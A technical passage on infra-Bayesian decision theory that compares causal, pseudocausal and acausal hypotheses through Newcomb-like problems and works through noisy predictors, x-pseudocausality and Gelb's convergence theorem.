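Suppose the agent follows $\pi^*$ but the predictor expects $\pi$. If everything that happens under this prediction is compatible with $\pi^*$, the agent never contradicts the prediction and ends up with the loss of $\pi$. Gelb's definition requires $\pi$ to be as good as $\pi^*$ whenever this can happen, so that the undetectable error does not increase the agent's loss.

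Full-box-dependent transparent Newcomb has two optimal policies, and both fail the test. An agent that always takes one box cannot refute the prediction that it would take one box if the box is empty and both if it is full, and this prediction costs it the million. An agent that takes both boxes if the box is empty and one if it is full cannot refute the prediction that it would always take both, which leaves it with $1,000.

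Kosoy considers Condition P very natural. A real agent is never completely certain which problem it faces, so if it observes something that should have had probability zero, it should conclude that it is in a different problem, and what it would have done in the original one no longer matters. This is a good reason to ignore what an agent would do if it saw something its model rules out. It is less persuasive for the full box, which has probability zero only for agents that would take both boxes. An agent with an optimal policy sees the full box in every episode and has no reason to doubt its model.

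### Between causal and acausal hypotheses

Kosoy and Appel use the condition to classify hypotheses. A belief function $\Theta$ is *causal* if some set of environments generates it, so that the agent's policy affects what happens only through the actions it takes. (The environments may carry scale factors and offsets, as they do after an update.) This holds if the environments whose results $\Theta$ allows under every policy together reproduce all of $\Theta(\pi)$ for each policy $\pi$. Under an *acausal* hypothesis, outcomes may depend on the policy in any way, including on what it would do in situations that never arise.

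Every causal belief function is pseudocausal. In an ordinary environment, the probability of a history depends only on the actions in it, so two policies that would both take those actions give the history the same probability, even if they differ elsewhere.

The formal version of Newcomb's original problem with a perfect predictor is causal. An ordinary environment that pays $1,000,000 for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both produces the same results. The formal problem doesn't record whether the box was full before the choice, so a learner can't distinguish a predictor from a machine that fills the box afterwards.

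The three kinds of hypothesis also need different hidden states when written as step-by-step models:

- In a causal hypothesis, a state can be a rule that says how the environment will respond to every possible sequence of actions.
- In a pseudocausal hypothesis, a state can be a single complete history, which Appel calls a *destiny*. As long as the agent's actions agree with the destiny, the next observation is the one it contains. If the agent departs from it, the result is a contradiction.
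- In an acausal hypothesis, a state has to include the agent's policy as well as the destiny, and the agent's choice of policy restricts which states the process can start in.

With a pseudocausal hypothesis, the agent's influence consists of making bad destinies inconsistent with its policy, which goes beyond ordinary cause and effect. In counterfactual mugging, the agent pays on heads because paying rules out the destinies in which the predictor expected a refusal. But the agent can rule out a destiny only if the destiny reaches a point where the agent would act differently. An agent that would take both boxes on seeing an empty one can't rule out the destiny "empty box, take both, $1,000", because it would act exactly as that destiny describes, even if it would take only one box on seeing a full one.

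### What a model driven by actions can represent

One might hope to rescue the full-box version with a cleverer supra-POMDP, perhaps one with more hidden states. A theorem that Appel proved in 2021 rules this out. Start with any model of this kind whose transitions are *regular*, which means that they satisfy some technical conditions that let one run the process forever. A model with finitely many states satisfies them automatically. The belief function that results from letting each policy interact with the model is then always pseudocausal, in the sense of the value-1 form. (It may need rescaling to meet the other requirements on belief functions.)

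The reason is simple when the copolicy, the environment's rule for choosing among the allowed transitions, is held fixed. The copolicy responds to states and actions but has no access to the agent's policy. A history that is compatible with both $\pi$ and $\pi'$ contains the same actions in either case, so it has the same probability under both. For any loss function,

$$\sum_{h\in C_{\pi'}}\mu_\sigma^{\pi}(h)L(h)\ \le\ \sum_h\mu_\sigma^{\pi'}(h)L(h),$$

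where $\mu_\sigma^\pi$ is the contribution that results when $\pi$ meets the copolicy $\sigma$. The right-hand side may include further histories that only $\pi'$ can produce, and these can only add to the loss. Since the inequality holds for each copolicy, it also holds for the worst one, which gives the value-1 form.

So a supra-POMDP that starts from a fixed set of states and responds only to actions cannot correctly describe the results of all four policies in the full-box version. Acausal hypotheses can also be written as step-by-step models, but only if the agent first updates the starting state on its chosen policy. A model that receives only one action at a time cannot include that update.

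A companion theorem shows that if the transitions always return sets of full probability distributions, with no probability lost to contradictions, the resulting belief function is causal. In these models, a hypothesis can therefore go beyond ordinary environments only when some probability is missing.

### Translating a hypothesis into ordinary environments

Pseudocausal hypotheses are still close to causal ones. Appel proved that replacing the contradictions in any pseudocausal hypothesis with Nirvana makes it causal and leaves its expected losses unchanged.

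The translation replaces each destiny $h$ with the environments that "defend" it. Such an environment returns the next observation in $h$ as long as the agent's actions agree with $h$, and returns Nirvana forever once the agent departs from $h$. (It may also return Nirvana earlier, but a worst-case planner can ignore that possibility.) Each is an ordinary environment, with a definite response to every action.

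Now suppose the agent follows $\pi'$. If $h$ is compatible with $\pi'$, the history runs its course and the loss is $L(h)$. If not, the agent reaches Nirvana and the loss is 0. The worst-case loss over all the destinies that the hypothesis allows is therefore

$$\max_{\pi}\ \max_{\mu\in\Theta(\pi)}\ \sum_{h\in C_{\pi'}}\mu(h)L(h).$$

By the value-1 form of the condition, no choice of $\pi$ can make this quantity larger than the original loss $\mathbb{E}_{\Theta(\pi')}[L]$, and the correct prediction $\pi=\pi'$ makes the two equal. The translation therefore preserves the worst-case loss of $\pi'$.

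The formula can also be applied to an acausal hypothesis, but then a wrong prediction may give a larger value than the correct one. Appel describes this step as allowing reality to mispredict the agent. The model $M_\nu$ allows the same misprediction in a Newcombian problem. When each $\Theta(\pi)$ contains only $\nu^\pi$, the formula gives the expected loss of $\pi'$ in $M_\nu$ over one episode. In the full-box version, this is 0.999 or 1 for policies whose true loss is 0.

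### Where the definitions disagree

The value-1 form has to hold for every loss function, which makes it a very strong requirement on a Newcombian problem. Choose a loss function that is 1 for a single history $h$ and 0 for all others. If $h$ is compatible with $\pi'$, the inequality becomes

$$\nu^\pi(h)\le\nu^{\pi'}(h).$$

If $h$ is also compatible with $\pi$, the same argument with the policies swapped gives the opposite inequality, so the two probabilities are equal. Any history compatible with two policies must therefore be equally likely under both, which holds only if the problem is causal.

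Counterfactual mugging fails this test. The history "tails, win $10,000" is compatible with both paying and refusing on heads, but it has probability 1/2 for an agent that would pay and 0 for one that would refuse. XOR blackmail fails too. The owner doesn't have to act in the history with termites and no letter, but that history has probability 0.01 for an owner who would pay and 0 for one who would refuse.

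Both problems satisfy Condition P. Under either policy, the agent has a positive probability of reaching the situation in which the policies differ, so each policy can produce results that are incompatible with the other. More generally, a problem satisfies Condition P whenever every situation the agent might face has a positive probability under every policy.

With the actual losses in these two problems, the value-1 form causes no trouble, because no wrong prediction in $M_\nu$ leads to a higher loss than the correct one. In a coordination problem due to Kosoy, a wrong prediction can lead to a higher loss. Omega tosses a fair coin and shows the agent the result, and the agent presses button A, B or C. Button C always pays $3. Buttons A and B pay $4 if Omega predicts that the agent would have pressed the same button had the coin landed the other way, and nothing otherwise. Let $4 have a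 loss of 0, $3 a loss of 0.25 and nothing a loss of 1. The best policies, always pressing A and always pressing B, have a loss of 0.

Condition P holds, since heads and tails each occur half the time whatever the policy. But suppose the agent always presses A, and Omega expects A on heads and B on tails. On heads, the agent gets nothing, a loss of 1, because Omega thinks it would have pressed B on tails. On tails, the agent contradicts the prediction, which counts as a loss of 0. The expected loss is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. Always pressing C has a worst-case expected loss of 0.25, so C is optimal under $M_\nu$ for a single episode.

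If contradictions had infinite value, the 50% chance of refuting Omega would be enough to exclude this prediction, and the agent would choose A or B. But contradictions have a loss of 0, so the reward for refuting Omega in one episode is too small. Satisfying Condition P or Gelb's definition therefore doesn't guarantee that the model is right about a single episode, though repeating the problem makes up for this in the long run.

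### The empty-box-dependent version

Condition P and Gelb's definition disagree about empty-box-dependent transparent Newcomb, in which the predictor leaves the million out if and only if the agent would take both boxes on seeing it missing. Let $1,001,000 have a loss of 0, $1,000,000 a loss of 0.001 and $1,000 a loss of 1. The model gives these losses:

| Agent's policy | Expected: always one | Expected: one if empty, both if full | Expected: both if empty | Worst case | True loss |
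|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always one box | 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| One if empty, both if full | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both if empty, one if full | 0.001 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always both boxes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The worst case equals the true loss for every policy, so the model ranks them correctly, with "one if empty, both if full" first.

Gelb's definition holds because every other policy leads to at least one outcome that is incompatible with the optimal policy. An agent that always takes one box will see two full boxes and take only one, where the optimal policy would take both. Under the two policies that take both boxes on seeing an empty one, the agent will see an empty box and take both, where the optimal policy would take one. If the predictor wrongly expects any of these three policies, an agent following the optimal policy proves the prediction wrong by acting differently.

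To check Condition P, compare two policies that aren't optimal:

1. Under "always one box", the predictor fills the box, and the agent takes it and leaves with $1,000,000. This happens with certainty.
2. The policy "both if empty, one if full" would act in the same way on seeing a full box, so this history is compatible with it.
3. Under "both if empty, one if full", however, the predictor leaves the box empty, and the agent takes both and gets $1,000.

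The problem violates condition P, which requires the two policies to have the same results. Kosoy reached the same conclusion in 2025 for a simplified version in which the agent always takes both boxes if the million is there.

The violation is harmless here because the error favours the agent. If the predictor wrongly expects that the agent would one-box on seeing an empty box, it fills the box, and the agent gets a million it wouldn't have got from a correct prediction. The agent can never detect this mistake, but an agent that plans for the worst case has no reason to rely on it. Condition P rules out every undetectable error, even a helpful one, while Gelb's definition rules out only those that make an optimal policy suboptimal.

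Gelb's definition therefore depends on the loss function as well as the predictor. Suppose the million is stolen, so that leaving with it has a loss of 1 and leaving with only the $1,000 has a loss of 0. The predictor follows the same rule as before. The optimal policies are now the two that take both boxes when the agent sees that one is empty. But if the predictor wrongly expects the agent to take only one box in that case, it fills the box, and neither policy is guaranteed to refute the prediction. The agent then leaves with the stolen million, so the problem no longer satisfies Gelb's definition.

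In Kosoy's 2025 formulation, a problem is "pseudocausal" if it satisfies Condition P and "stable" if it satisfies Gelb's definition. Every pseudocausal problem in this sense is stable, because if $\operatorname{supp}\nu^\pi\subseteq C_{\pi^*}$, Condition P makes the results of $\pi$ and $\pi^*$ identical, so both are optimal. The converse fails, since the empty-box-dependent version is stable but not pseudocausal.

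| Problem, with a perfect predictor | Value-1 form | Condition P | Gelb's definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | yes | yes | yes |
| XOR blackmail | no | yes | yes |
| Counterfactual mugging | no | yes | yes |
| Kosoy's coordination problem | no | yes | yes |
| Empty-box-dependent transparent Newcomb | no | no | yes |
| Full-box-dependent transparent Newcomb | no | no | no |

The value-1 column describes the problems themselves. Because the supra-POMDP built from any of these problems also allows for wrong predictions, it satisfies the value-1 form, as Appel's theorem requires.

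### Good situations and bad ones

Appel gave a rule of thumb for telling which problems cause trouble. A perfect predictor is harmless if the agent has to make a bad situation worse to prevent it, but harmful if the agent has to make a good situation worse to bring it about.

In the empty-box-dependent version, the agent resolves to make the bad situation, an empty box, even worse by leaving the $1,000 behind, and because of this it never sees an empty box. If the predictor wrongly doubts the agent's resolve, it leaves the box empty, which lets the agent prove it wrong. In the full-box-dependent version, the agent resolves to make the good situation, a full box, slightly worse by giving up the $1,000. A predictor that doubts this resolve also leaves the box empty, so the agent doesn't see the full box it would need to prove the predictor wrong.

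Threats and promises differ in the same way. Suppose a shopkeeper would fight any extortionist, even if fighting cost more than paying. An extortionist who wrongly expects the shopkeeper to give in will make the demand and discover the mistake. But suppose a borrower would repay a loan even if nobody could force her to. If a lender wrongly expects her to default and refuses the loan, she never gets the chance to show that she would have repaid it.

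The rule fits Gelb's definition better than Condition P does, because it treats the empty-box-dependent version as harmless. It also leaves out problems such as counterfactual mugging, where the agent's policy neither prevents the costly situation nor brings it about. The coin lands heads half the time whatever the agent would do, so the agent always has some chance of exposing a false prediction. In the full-box-dependent version, the agent has no such chance only because the predictor never fills the box for an agent it expects to take both. If the predictor sometimes did so by mistake, the agent would have a chance to refute the prediction.

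## Noisy predictors and the chance of refutation

Gelb worked out a noisy version of full-box-dependent transparent Newcomb. The predictor always fills the box if the agent would take one box on seeing it full, and fills it with probability $\varepsilon$ if the agent would take both.

The direction of the predictor's error matters. If its only error were sometimes leaving the box empty for agents it expected to take one box, an agent it expected to take both would still never see a full box, and so could never prove it wrong.

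### A single episode

Let the loss be 0 for $1,001,000, 0.001 for $1,000,000, 0.999 for $1,000 and 1 for nothing. An agent that takes only the opaque box when it sees that the box is full always gets the million. An agent that always takes both boxes gets $1,001,000 with probability $\varepsilon$ and $1,000 otherwise, so its expected loss is $0.999(1-\varepsilon)$. Taking one box is therefore better for any $\varepsilon$ below about 0.999.

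The noisy problem satisfies both Condition P and Gelb's definition of pseudocausality. Any policy that takes both boxes on seeing a full one now has a chance $\varepsilon$ of doing so, and no optimal policy would act that way. But the supra-POMDP $M_\nu$, which allows every prediction and drops the cases that refute it, still gives a poor answer for a single episode. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the losses are:

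| Agent's policy | Expected: one box if full | Expected: one if empty, both if full | Expected: always both | Worst case | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always one box | 0.001 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.001 |
| One if empty, both if full | 0 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Both if empty, one if full | 0.001 | 0 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.001 |
| Always both boxes | 0 | 0 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The two policies that take both boxes on seeing an empty one still tie for first, although one earns a million dollars and the other usually earns a thousand. A 1% chance of refuting the predictor removes only 1% of the loss from a false prediction.

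In the 2020 version of the theory, where refuting a prediction has infinite value, any positive $\varepsilon$ would be enough to rule out the false prediction in one episode. When a contradiction only gives a loss of 0, the agent needs more episodes.

### Many episodes

A contradiction ends the run, and the model then drops that run's probability along with the losses from its earlier episodes. A false prediction can therefore keep causing the agent losses only as long as the box is empty in every episode.

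Suppose the agent's policy in every episode is "both if empty, one if full", and the environment always predicts that it will take both. The agent's actions match this prediction in all $n$ episodes with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, so the mean loss is $0.999(1-\varepsilon)^n$. An agent that always takes both boxes never contradicts the prediction, and its mean loss is $0.999(1-\varepsilon)$ for any $n$. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the two policies have mean losses of 0.979 and 0.989 after two episodes, and about 0.007 and 0.989 after 500.

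The environment can do better than this by predicting correctly in most episodes, which gives the one-boxing agent a mean loss close to 0.001. Gelb concludes that, given enough episodes, taking one box when the agent sees that it is full is optimal in the model, and that the model's optimal loss converges to that of the real problem.

### The cost of a small error rate

Gelb's example gives the limit but no rate. The estimate that follows is new arithmetic on the same model, not a published result.

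Let the environment mispredict the agent in $k$ of the $n$ episodes and predict correctly in the rest. The run survives with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^k$, and the mean loss is

$$(1-\varepsilon)^k\,\frac{0.999\,k+0.001\,(n-k)}{n}\;\approx\;(1-\varepsilon)^k\,\frac{k}{n}.$$

Each extra misprediction spoils one more episode but costs the environment a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the surviving probability. The approximate expression is largest when $k$ is about $1/\varepsilon$, where it is close to

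$$\frac{1}{e\,\varepsilon\,n}.$$

For $\varepsilon=0.01$, the environment does most harm with about 100 mispredictions, and the mean loss is then about $37/n$. If there are fewer than 100 episodes, it mispredicts in all of them. The exact formula gives:

| Episodes | Most harmful number of mispredictions | Worst-case mean loss, one box if full | Worst-case mean loss, always both |
|---|---|---|---|
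| 1 | 1 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.903 | 0.989 |
| 100 | 99 | 0.366 | 0.989 |
| 1,000 | 98 | 0.037 | 0.989 |
| 10,000 | 89 | 0.004 | 0.989 |
| 100,000 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.989 |

A policy's true expected loss is never higher than its expected loss in the model. An agent that follows the model's best policy over 1,000 episodes therefore has a true expected loss of at most 0.037 per episode, equivalent to missing the million about 37 times. Excluding the unavoidable loss of 0.001 per episode, the total loss never exceeds about 37 missed prizes, and it falls in longer runs, to about 30 over 10,000 episodes. From 98,901 episodes on, even one misprediction can no longer raise the agent's expected loss in the model, because it would add less to the mean loss than the 1% chance of a contradiction would take away.

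The number of episodes needed grows in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$. To bring the bound down to 0.1, the agent needs about 370 episodes if the error rate is 1%, 3,700 if it is 0.1%, and 3.7 million if it is one in a million. At $\varepsilon=0$, the survival factor is always 1, so the environment can mispredict in every episode with no chance of refutation, and the bound stays at 0.999 however many episodes there are.

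The guarantee also depends on how the agent's hypotheses describe the noise. Suppose a hypothesis only limits the error rate to between 0 and 1%. Under the worst-case rule, the guarantee must then cover error rates arbitrarily close to 0, so no number of episodes makes it useful. The agent does better with a series of hypotheses, such as "at least 1%", "at least 0.1%" and "at least 0.01%", each with its own weight in the prior. If the true rate is 0.5%, the second hypothesis is true and gives a bound of about $370/n$, plus whatever the agent loses while learning.

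### Exposure and harm

The noisy problem shows that the chance of exposing a misprediction matters, as well as whether it can be exposed at all. In 2021 Appel introduced a graded condition, *x-pseudocausality*, which compares this chance with how large a change the misprediction makes.

The measure of change is the *total variation distance* $d_{TV}(\mu,\mu')$, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any one event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no outcomes in common. Let $x$ be a number above 0 and at most 1. A belief function $\Theta$ whose values are sets of probability distributions is x-pseudocausal if, for all policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ and every $\mu\in\Theta(\pi)$,

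$$\mu(\text{histories outside } C_{\pi'})\;\ge\;x\cdot\min_{\mu'\in\Theta(\pi')}d_{TV}(\mu,\mu').$$

Here the environment predicts $\pi$ but the agent follows $\pi'$. The left side is the probability that the agent acts against the prediction. The distance on the right measures how far the misprediction moves the world from anything that could have happened under a correct prediction. So if a misprediction has a large effect, the agent must also have a large chance of refuting it.

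Consider a single episode of the noisy problem in which the agent would take both boxes if the box is empty and one if it is full, but the predictor expects it always to take both. The agent exposes the mistake only if it sees a full box, which has probability $\varepsilon$. Under a correct prediction, the agent would certainly see a full box and take one. Under the false prediction, it either sees an empty box or sees a full one and is expected to take both. These distributions share no outcomes, so their distance is 1 and $x$ can be at most $\varepsilon$. No other pair of policies gives a lower ratio of exposure probability to distance, so the largest possible value of $x$ is exactly $\varepsilon$.

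The same calculation for the earlier problems gives:

| Problem, one episode | Largest possible $x$ |
|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | 1 |
| Counterfactual mugging | 0.5 |
| Kosoy's coordination problem | 0.5 |
| XOR blackmail | 0.01 |
| Noisy full-box-dependent transparent Newcomb | $\varepsilon$ |
| Full-box-dependent transparent Newcomb, perfect predictor | none |
| Empty-box-dependent transparent Newcomb, perfect predictor | none |

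For a Newcombian problem with finitely many policies, some positive $x$ exists exactly when Condition P holds, because Condition P requires that a misprediction with no chance of exposure change nothing. A low value of $x$ isn't always bad, because the definition ignores the actual losses and so counts helpful changes along with harmful ones. In XOR blackmail, for example, the blackmailer who wrongly expects a refusal has only a 1% chance of being exposed, but this mistake helps the owner.

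Kosoy suggested on AXRP that pseudocausality can be viewed as a fairness condition, a criterion for which decision problems an agent should be expected to solve. Without such a condition, one can always invent a predictor that punishes a particular kind of agent. On this reading, a problem can be more or less fair depending on $x$.

### Anubis and the value of refutation

Appel illustrates a low $x$ with an agent that dies in Egypt and comes before Anubis. Anubis judges the agent solely by what it would do in a situation that has probability $\varepsilon$, and either admits it to the afterlife or has the monster Ammit devour it. If he wrongly expects the agent to behave badly in that situation, Ammit devours an agent that deserved the afterlife. The agent has only about an $\varepsilon$ chance of proving him wrong, which is far too small to make up for the harm.

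There are two ways to remove the problem. Anubis could give the improbable situation little weight, so that a mistake about it barely changes the agent's chance of being devoured. Or being devoured could matter less to the agent, relative to refuting a prediction. If the afterlife has a loss of 0.999, being devoured a loss of 1, and a contradiction a loss of 0, then a 0.001 chance of a contradiction is enough to offset the extra loss from being devoured.

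Appel's Proposition 3 shows that if a belief function is x-pseudocausal and every loss lies between $1-x$ and 1, then allowing the environment to mispredict the agent doesn't change any policy's worst-case loss. Appel's proofs of Theorems 6–8 and Propositions 2 and 3 also show that, for sets of probability distributions, x-pseudocausality is equivalent to requiring the value-1 form of pseudocausality only for loss functions with values in this range. When $x=1$, x-pseudocausality is the value-1 form.

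The key step compares a distribution $\mu$ that results from a misprediction with $\mu'$, the closest distribution that a correct prediction allows. Let $d$ be the distance between them.

1. Split each distribution into the part they share and a remainder. Both remainders have total probability $d$.
2. The agent's policy is compatible with the whole of the shared part, so any contradiction must come from the remainder of $\mu$. By x-pseudocausality, contradictions remove at least $xd$ of it.
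3. At most $(1-x)d$ of this remainder survives. Since no loss exceeds 1, it adds at most $(1-x)d$ to the expected loss.
4. The remainder of $\mu'$ has probability $d$ and losses of at least $1-x$, so it adds at least $(1-x)d$.

The misprediction is therefore never worse for the agent than the correct prediction.

Replacing $L$ with $1-x(1-L)$ moves any problem's losses into the required range without changing the true ranking of policies. In Kosoy's coordination problem, the agent earns $4 by pressing A whatever the coin shows, but only if Omega predicts this correctly, while button C always pays $3. With $x=0.5$, the losses become 0.5 for $4, 0.625 for $3 and 1 for nothing. If Omega wrongly expects B on tails, an agent that always presses A has a loss of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, the same as under a correct prediction. Button C has a loss of 0.625, so the model now correctly ranks A above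 C. In the noisy transparent problem with $\varepsilon=0.01$, the worst-case losses become 0.99001 for "both if empty, one if full" and 0.99989 for always taking both, so one episode is enough to rank them.

The drawback is that the agent has a stronger incentive to act unpredictably. Suppose a hypothesis gives the agent a 0.9 chance of taking a safe road, with a loss of 0, and a 0.1 chance of driving off a cliff, with a loss of 1. If outcomes that contradict the agent's choice count as 0, the safe road has an expected loss of 0 and the cliff has an expected loss of 0.1. Squeezing the losses into the range from 0.99 to 1 raises the safe road's expected loss to 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891 and leaves the cliff's at 0.1. The agent now drives off the cliff because the hypothesis made that unlikely. As with the cosmic ray, a hypothesis that leaves the choice completely open avoids this, but a badly written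 hypothesis does more harm when the agent values refutation so highly.

Repetition helps by averaging the loss over episodes, without raising $x$. A misprediction in one of 1,000 episodes still has only an $\varepsilon$ chance of exposure, and it can still change the full record with certainty, so the distance is 1. But it adds at most 1/1,000 to the mean loss. Proposition 3 doesn't benefit from this averaging because it allows for any loss function in its range, including one that depends entirely on that one episode.

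### Exploration that the predictor foresees

Kosoy and Appel proposed two other repairs in 2020, for predictors that make no mistakes. In one, the agent supplies the noise. It intends to follow a policy, but a coin toss before each episode has a small probability of making it explore by doing the opposite. The predictor foresees the toss as well as the agent's intention, so when the agent is going to explore, the predictor does the opposite of what it would normally do with the box.

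An agent might intend to take both boxes if it sees an empty one and one box if it sees a full one, while the predictor wrongly believes it always intends to take both. Normally the predictor leaves the box empty, and the agent takes both without exposing the error. When the coin lands on exploration, the predictor expects the agent to take one box, so it fills the box. The agent sees the full box and intends to take one, but the coin makes it take both. Its intention contradicts the prediction, so under the hypothesis the agent goes to Nirvana.

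This repair works only if the agent's intentions are among the things the predictor can get wrong, and the agent knows what it intended even when it did something else. The predictor must also foresee how the coin lands. If it knew only the agent's intended policy, it would leave the box empty in exploratory episodes too, and the agent would never see a full box.

Exploration has a cost even when the predictor is right about the agent's intention. In an exploratory episode, the predictor leaves the box empty for a one-boxer. The agent sees it empty, intends to take both, and does the opposite, so it leaves with nothing. If it explores with probability $\varepsilon$, this adds about $\varepsilon$ to its mean loss. With a loss of 0 for contradictions, the earlier arithmetic gives a total of roughly

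$$\varepsilon+\frac{1}{e\,\varepsilon\,n}.$$

The best exploration rate is then $1/\sqrt{en}$. Over 10,000 episodes, this rate is about 0.6% and the bound is about 0.012. If the predictor had a natural error rate of 1%, the bound would be 0.004 over the same period.

### Infinitesimal chances

The other repair keeps the predictor perfect and does not require the agent to explore, but treats the refuting situation as possible with a probability smaller than any positive number. It starts from a discontinuity in the agent's loss in the noisy problem. If refutation has infinite value, a false prediction gives the agent a loss of minus infinity at any positive error rate, but at an error rate of zero the loss jumps to that of an empty box. A closed set of environments that contains all the noisy versions must also contain their limit, where a false prediction can still leave the box empty but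 has no chance of being refuted.

A *surmeasure* prevents the jump. It is an ordinary measure over histories plus a label, "possible" or "impossible", for each history that ends in Nirvana. Any such history with positive probability must be labeled "possible", but one with probability zero may be too. Kosoy and Appel write the probability of a zero-probability history labeled "possible" as $0^+$ and still give the history infinite value, so a worst-case planner avoids it. They also change the distance between measures so that two surmeasures that disagree about whether a given Nirvana history is possible can't come arbitrarily close to each other. A sequence of surmeasures in which refutation is always possible therefore can't converge to a surmeasure in which it is impossible.

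This device let Kosoy and Appel translate any acausal hypothesis that meets their standard conditions into a set of environments with infinitesimal chances, and recover the original by removing the Nirvana outcomes. The translation covers full-box-dependent transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor. They added that anyone who dislikes surmeasures can work with the acausal hypothesis directly.

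The repair works only because Nirvana has infinite value. If a contradiction instead has a loss of 0, an infinitesimal chance of one does not reduce the expected loss, and the chance remains infinitesimal over any finite number of episodes. Surmeasures also don't help an agent discover that it faces such a predictor, since Kosoy and Appel's 2020 treatment assumes that the agent already has the right hypothesis.

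## What the theorems guarantee, and how fast

Gelb proved in 2025 that when an agent has the right hypothesis, the best policy for its model is also good in the real problem. The theorem holds for every Newcombian problem that satisfies her definition of pseudocausality, provided the agent faces the problem repeatedly and puts enough weight on the future. It does not cover how the agent comes to have the right hypothesis or how long that takes. The literature on regret bounds addresses those questions, but mostly for simpler hypotheses than Newcomb-like problems need.

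### Gelb's theorem

Let $\nu$ be a Newcombian problem and $M_\nu$ its supra-POMDP, which allows every prediction and drops the runs in which the agent contradicts one. The agent plays an endless series of episodes, and episode $k$ counts with weight $(1-\gamma)\gamma^k$ in the total loss $L^\gamma$. If $\nu$ is pseudocausal, the lowest loss in the model approaches the lowest loss in the real problem:

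$$\lim_{\gamma\to1}\Big|\min_\pi \mathbb{E}_{M_\nu^{\pi}}[L^\gamma]-\min_\pi\mathbb{E}_{\nu^{\pi}}[L^\gamma]\Big|=0.$$

The second half of the theorem is the part an agent can use. If a family of policies $\pi_\gamma$ satisfies

$$\lim_{\gamma\to1}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{M_\nu^{\pi_\gamma}}[L^\gamma]-\min_\pi\mathbb{E}_{M_\nu^{\pi}}[L^\gamma]\Big)=0,$$

then the same holds with $\nu$ in place of $M_\nu$. In other words, policies that become optimal for the model as $\gamma$ tends to 1 also become optimal for the problem.

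One direction of the proof needs no assumption about $\nu$. The environment in $M_\nu$ can always predict correctly, so a policy's loss in $M_\nu$ is never lower than its true loss. Therefore no policy can have a loss in $M_\nu$ below $L^*$, the lowest expected loss in a single episode of $\nu$.

For the other direction, take an optimal policy $\pi^*$ of the kind that Gelb's definition requires, and let the agent follow it in every episode. If the environment makes a prediction that gives the agent a loss greater than $L^*$ in some episode, the agent must have some chance of refuting that prediction. Otherwise everything that happens under the prediction would be compatible with $\pi^*$, so by pseudocausality the predicted policy would also be optimal, and the loss would be exactly $L^*$. An episode has only finitely many possible predictions, so the probability that a harmful one goes unrefuted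 has a maximum $\alpha<1$.

If the environment makes $m$ harmful predictions, the run survives with probability at most $\alpha^m$, which also limits the loss to $\alpha^m$. A second limit comes from the discounting. Even if the harmful predictions come first, where they weigh most, and each causes a loss of 1, the total is at most $1-\gamma^m+\gamma^mL^*$. Many harmful predictions make the first limit small, and few of them keep the second close to $L^*$. For any whole number $M$, the two together give a loss of at most

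$$L^*+(1-\gamma^M)+\alpha^M,$$

where the middle term pays for the first $M$ harmful predictions and the last term for any beyond them. With $M$ fixed, the middle term vanishes as $\gamma$ tends to 1, and a large enough $M$ makes the last term as small as one likes. The lowest loss in the model therefore tends to $L^*$. The second half of the theorem follows at once, because a policy's true loss lies between $L^*$ and its loss in the model.

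Gelb states no rate, but the bound implies one for each problem. In the noisy version of full-box-dependent transparent Newcomb with a 1% error rate, $\alpha$ is 0.99. For $\gamma=0.9999$, choosing $M=459$ shows that the lowest loss in the model exceeds $L^*$ by at most 0.055. For $\gamma=0.99999$ and $M=688$, the excess is at most 0.008. No single rate covers all pseudocausal problems, because $\alpha$ can be arbitrarily close to 1, for example when the predictor's error rate is very small.

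In Kosoy's coordination problem, where $\alpha$ is 1/2, convergence is very fast. For a single episode, the model wrongly prefers the safe button C, with a loss of 0.25, to always pressing A. Over $n$ equally weighted episodes, $k$ harmful mispredictions give the agent that always presses A a mean loss of

$$\Big(\frac12\Big)^k\frac kn\;\le\;\frac1{2n}.$$

The two policies tie at two episodes, and from three episodes on the model ranks A above C.

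### From planning to learning

In Gelb's theorem, the agent plans with $M_\nu$ and so already knows which problem it faces. A learner starts with a class of candidates, $M_{\nu_1}, M_{\nu_2},\ldots$, one for each problem it considers possible. If this class is learnable and every $\nu_i$ is pseudocausal, the theorem applies to each $\nu_i$, so a family of policies that learns the class also has vanishing regret on each of the real problems. By the result on priors for learnable classes, planning with any prior that gives each candidate a positive weight produces such a family.

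The theorem does not establish whether a given class is learnable. Sometimes this is easy to show. If the class contains only Newcomb's problem and a reversed version in which the predictor rewards two-boxers, the agent can take one box in the first episode and see whether it gets the million. It then knows which policy to follow, and the experiment reduces its utility by at most $1-\gamma$. Larger classes require a proof of learnability.

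A proof of learnability may be of little practical use, because regret can tend to zero arbitrarily slowly. An agent with a finite life needs a bound on its regret after a given number of episodes, and an algorithm that achieves this bound and runs in reasonable time. These requirements are much stronger, and so far researchers have met them only for narrower kinds of hypotheses.

### Regret rates for worst-case hypotheses

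Papers on regret rates usually report the total regret over $T$ rounds rather than the average per round. If the total grows like $\sqrt T$, the average shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$, so the learner needs four times as many rounds to halve the average. If the total grows like $T^{2/3}$, the learner needs eight times as many. The notation $\tilde O(\sqrt T)$ means "at most on the order of $\sqrt T$, ignoring logarithmic factors".

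The oldest relevant bound comes from game theory. *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2020) studies a player who sees the state of a game and its own payoffs but never the opponent's moves. A decision process whose transitions come from credal sets is such a game, where the opponent is the environment and picks a distribution from each set. The player's regret compares its results with the value of the game, the best result it could guarantee against any opponent. Infra-Bayesian regret is defined the same way.

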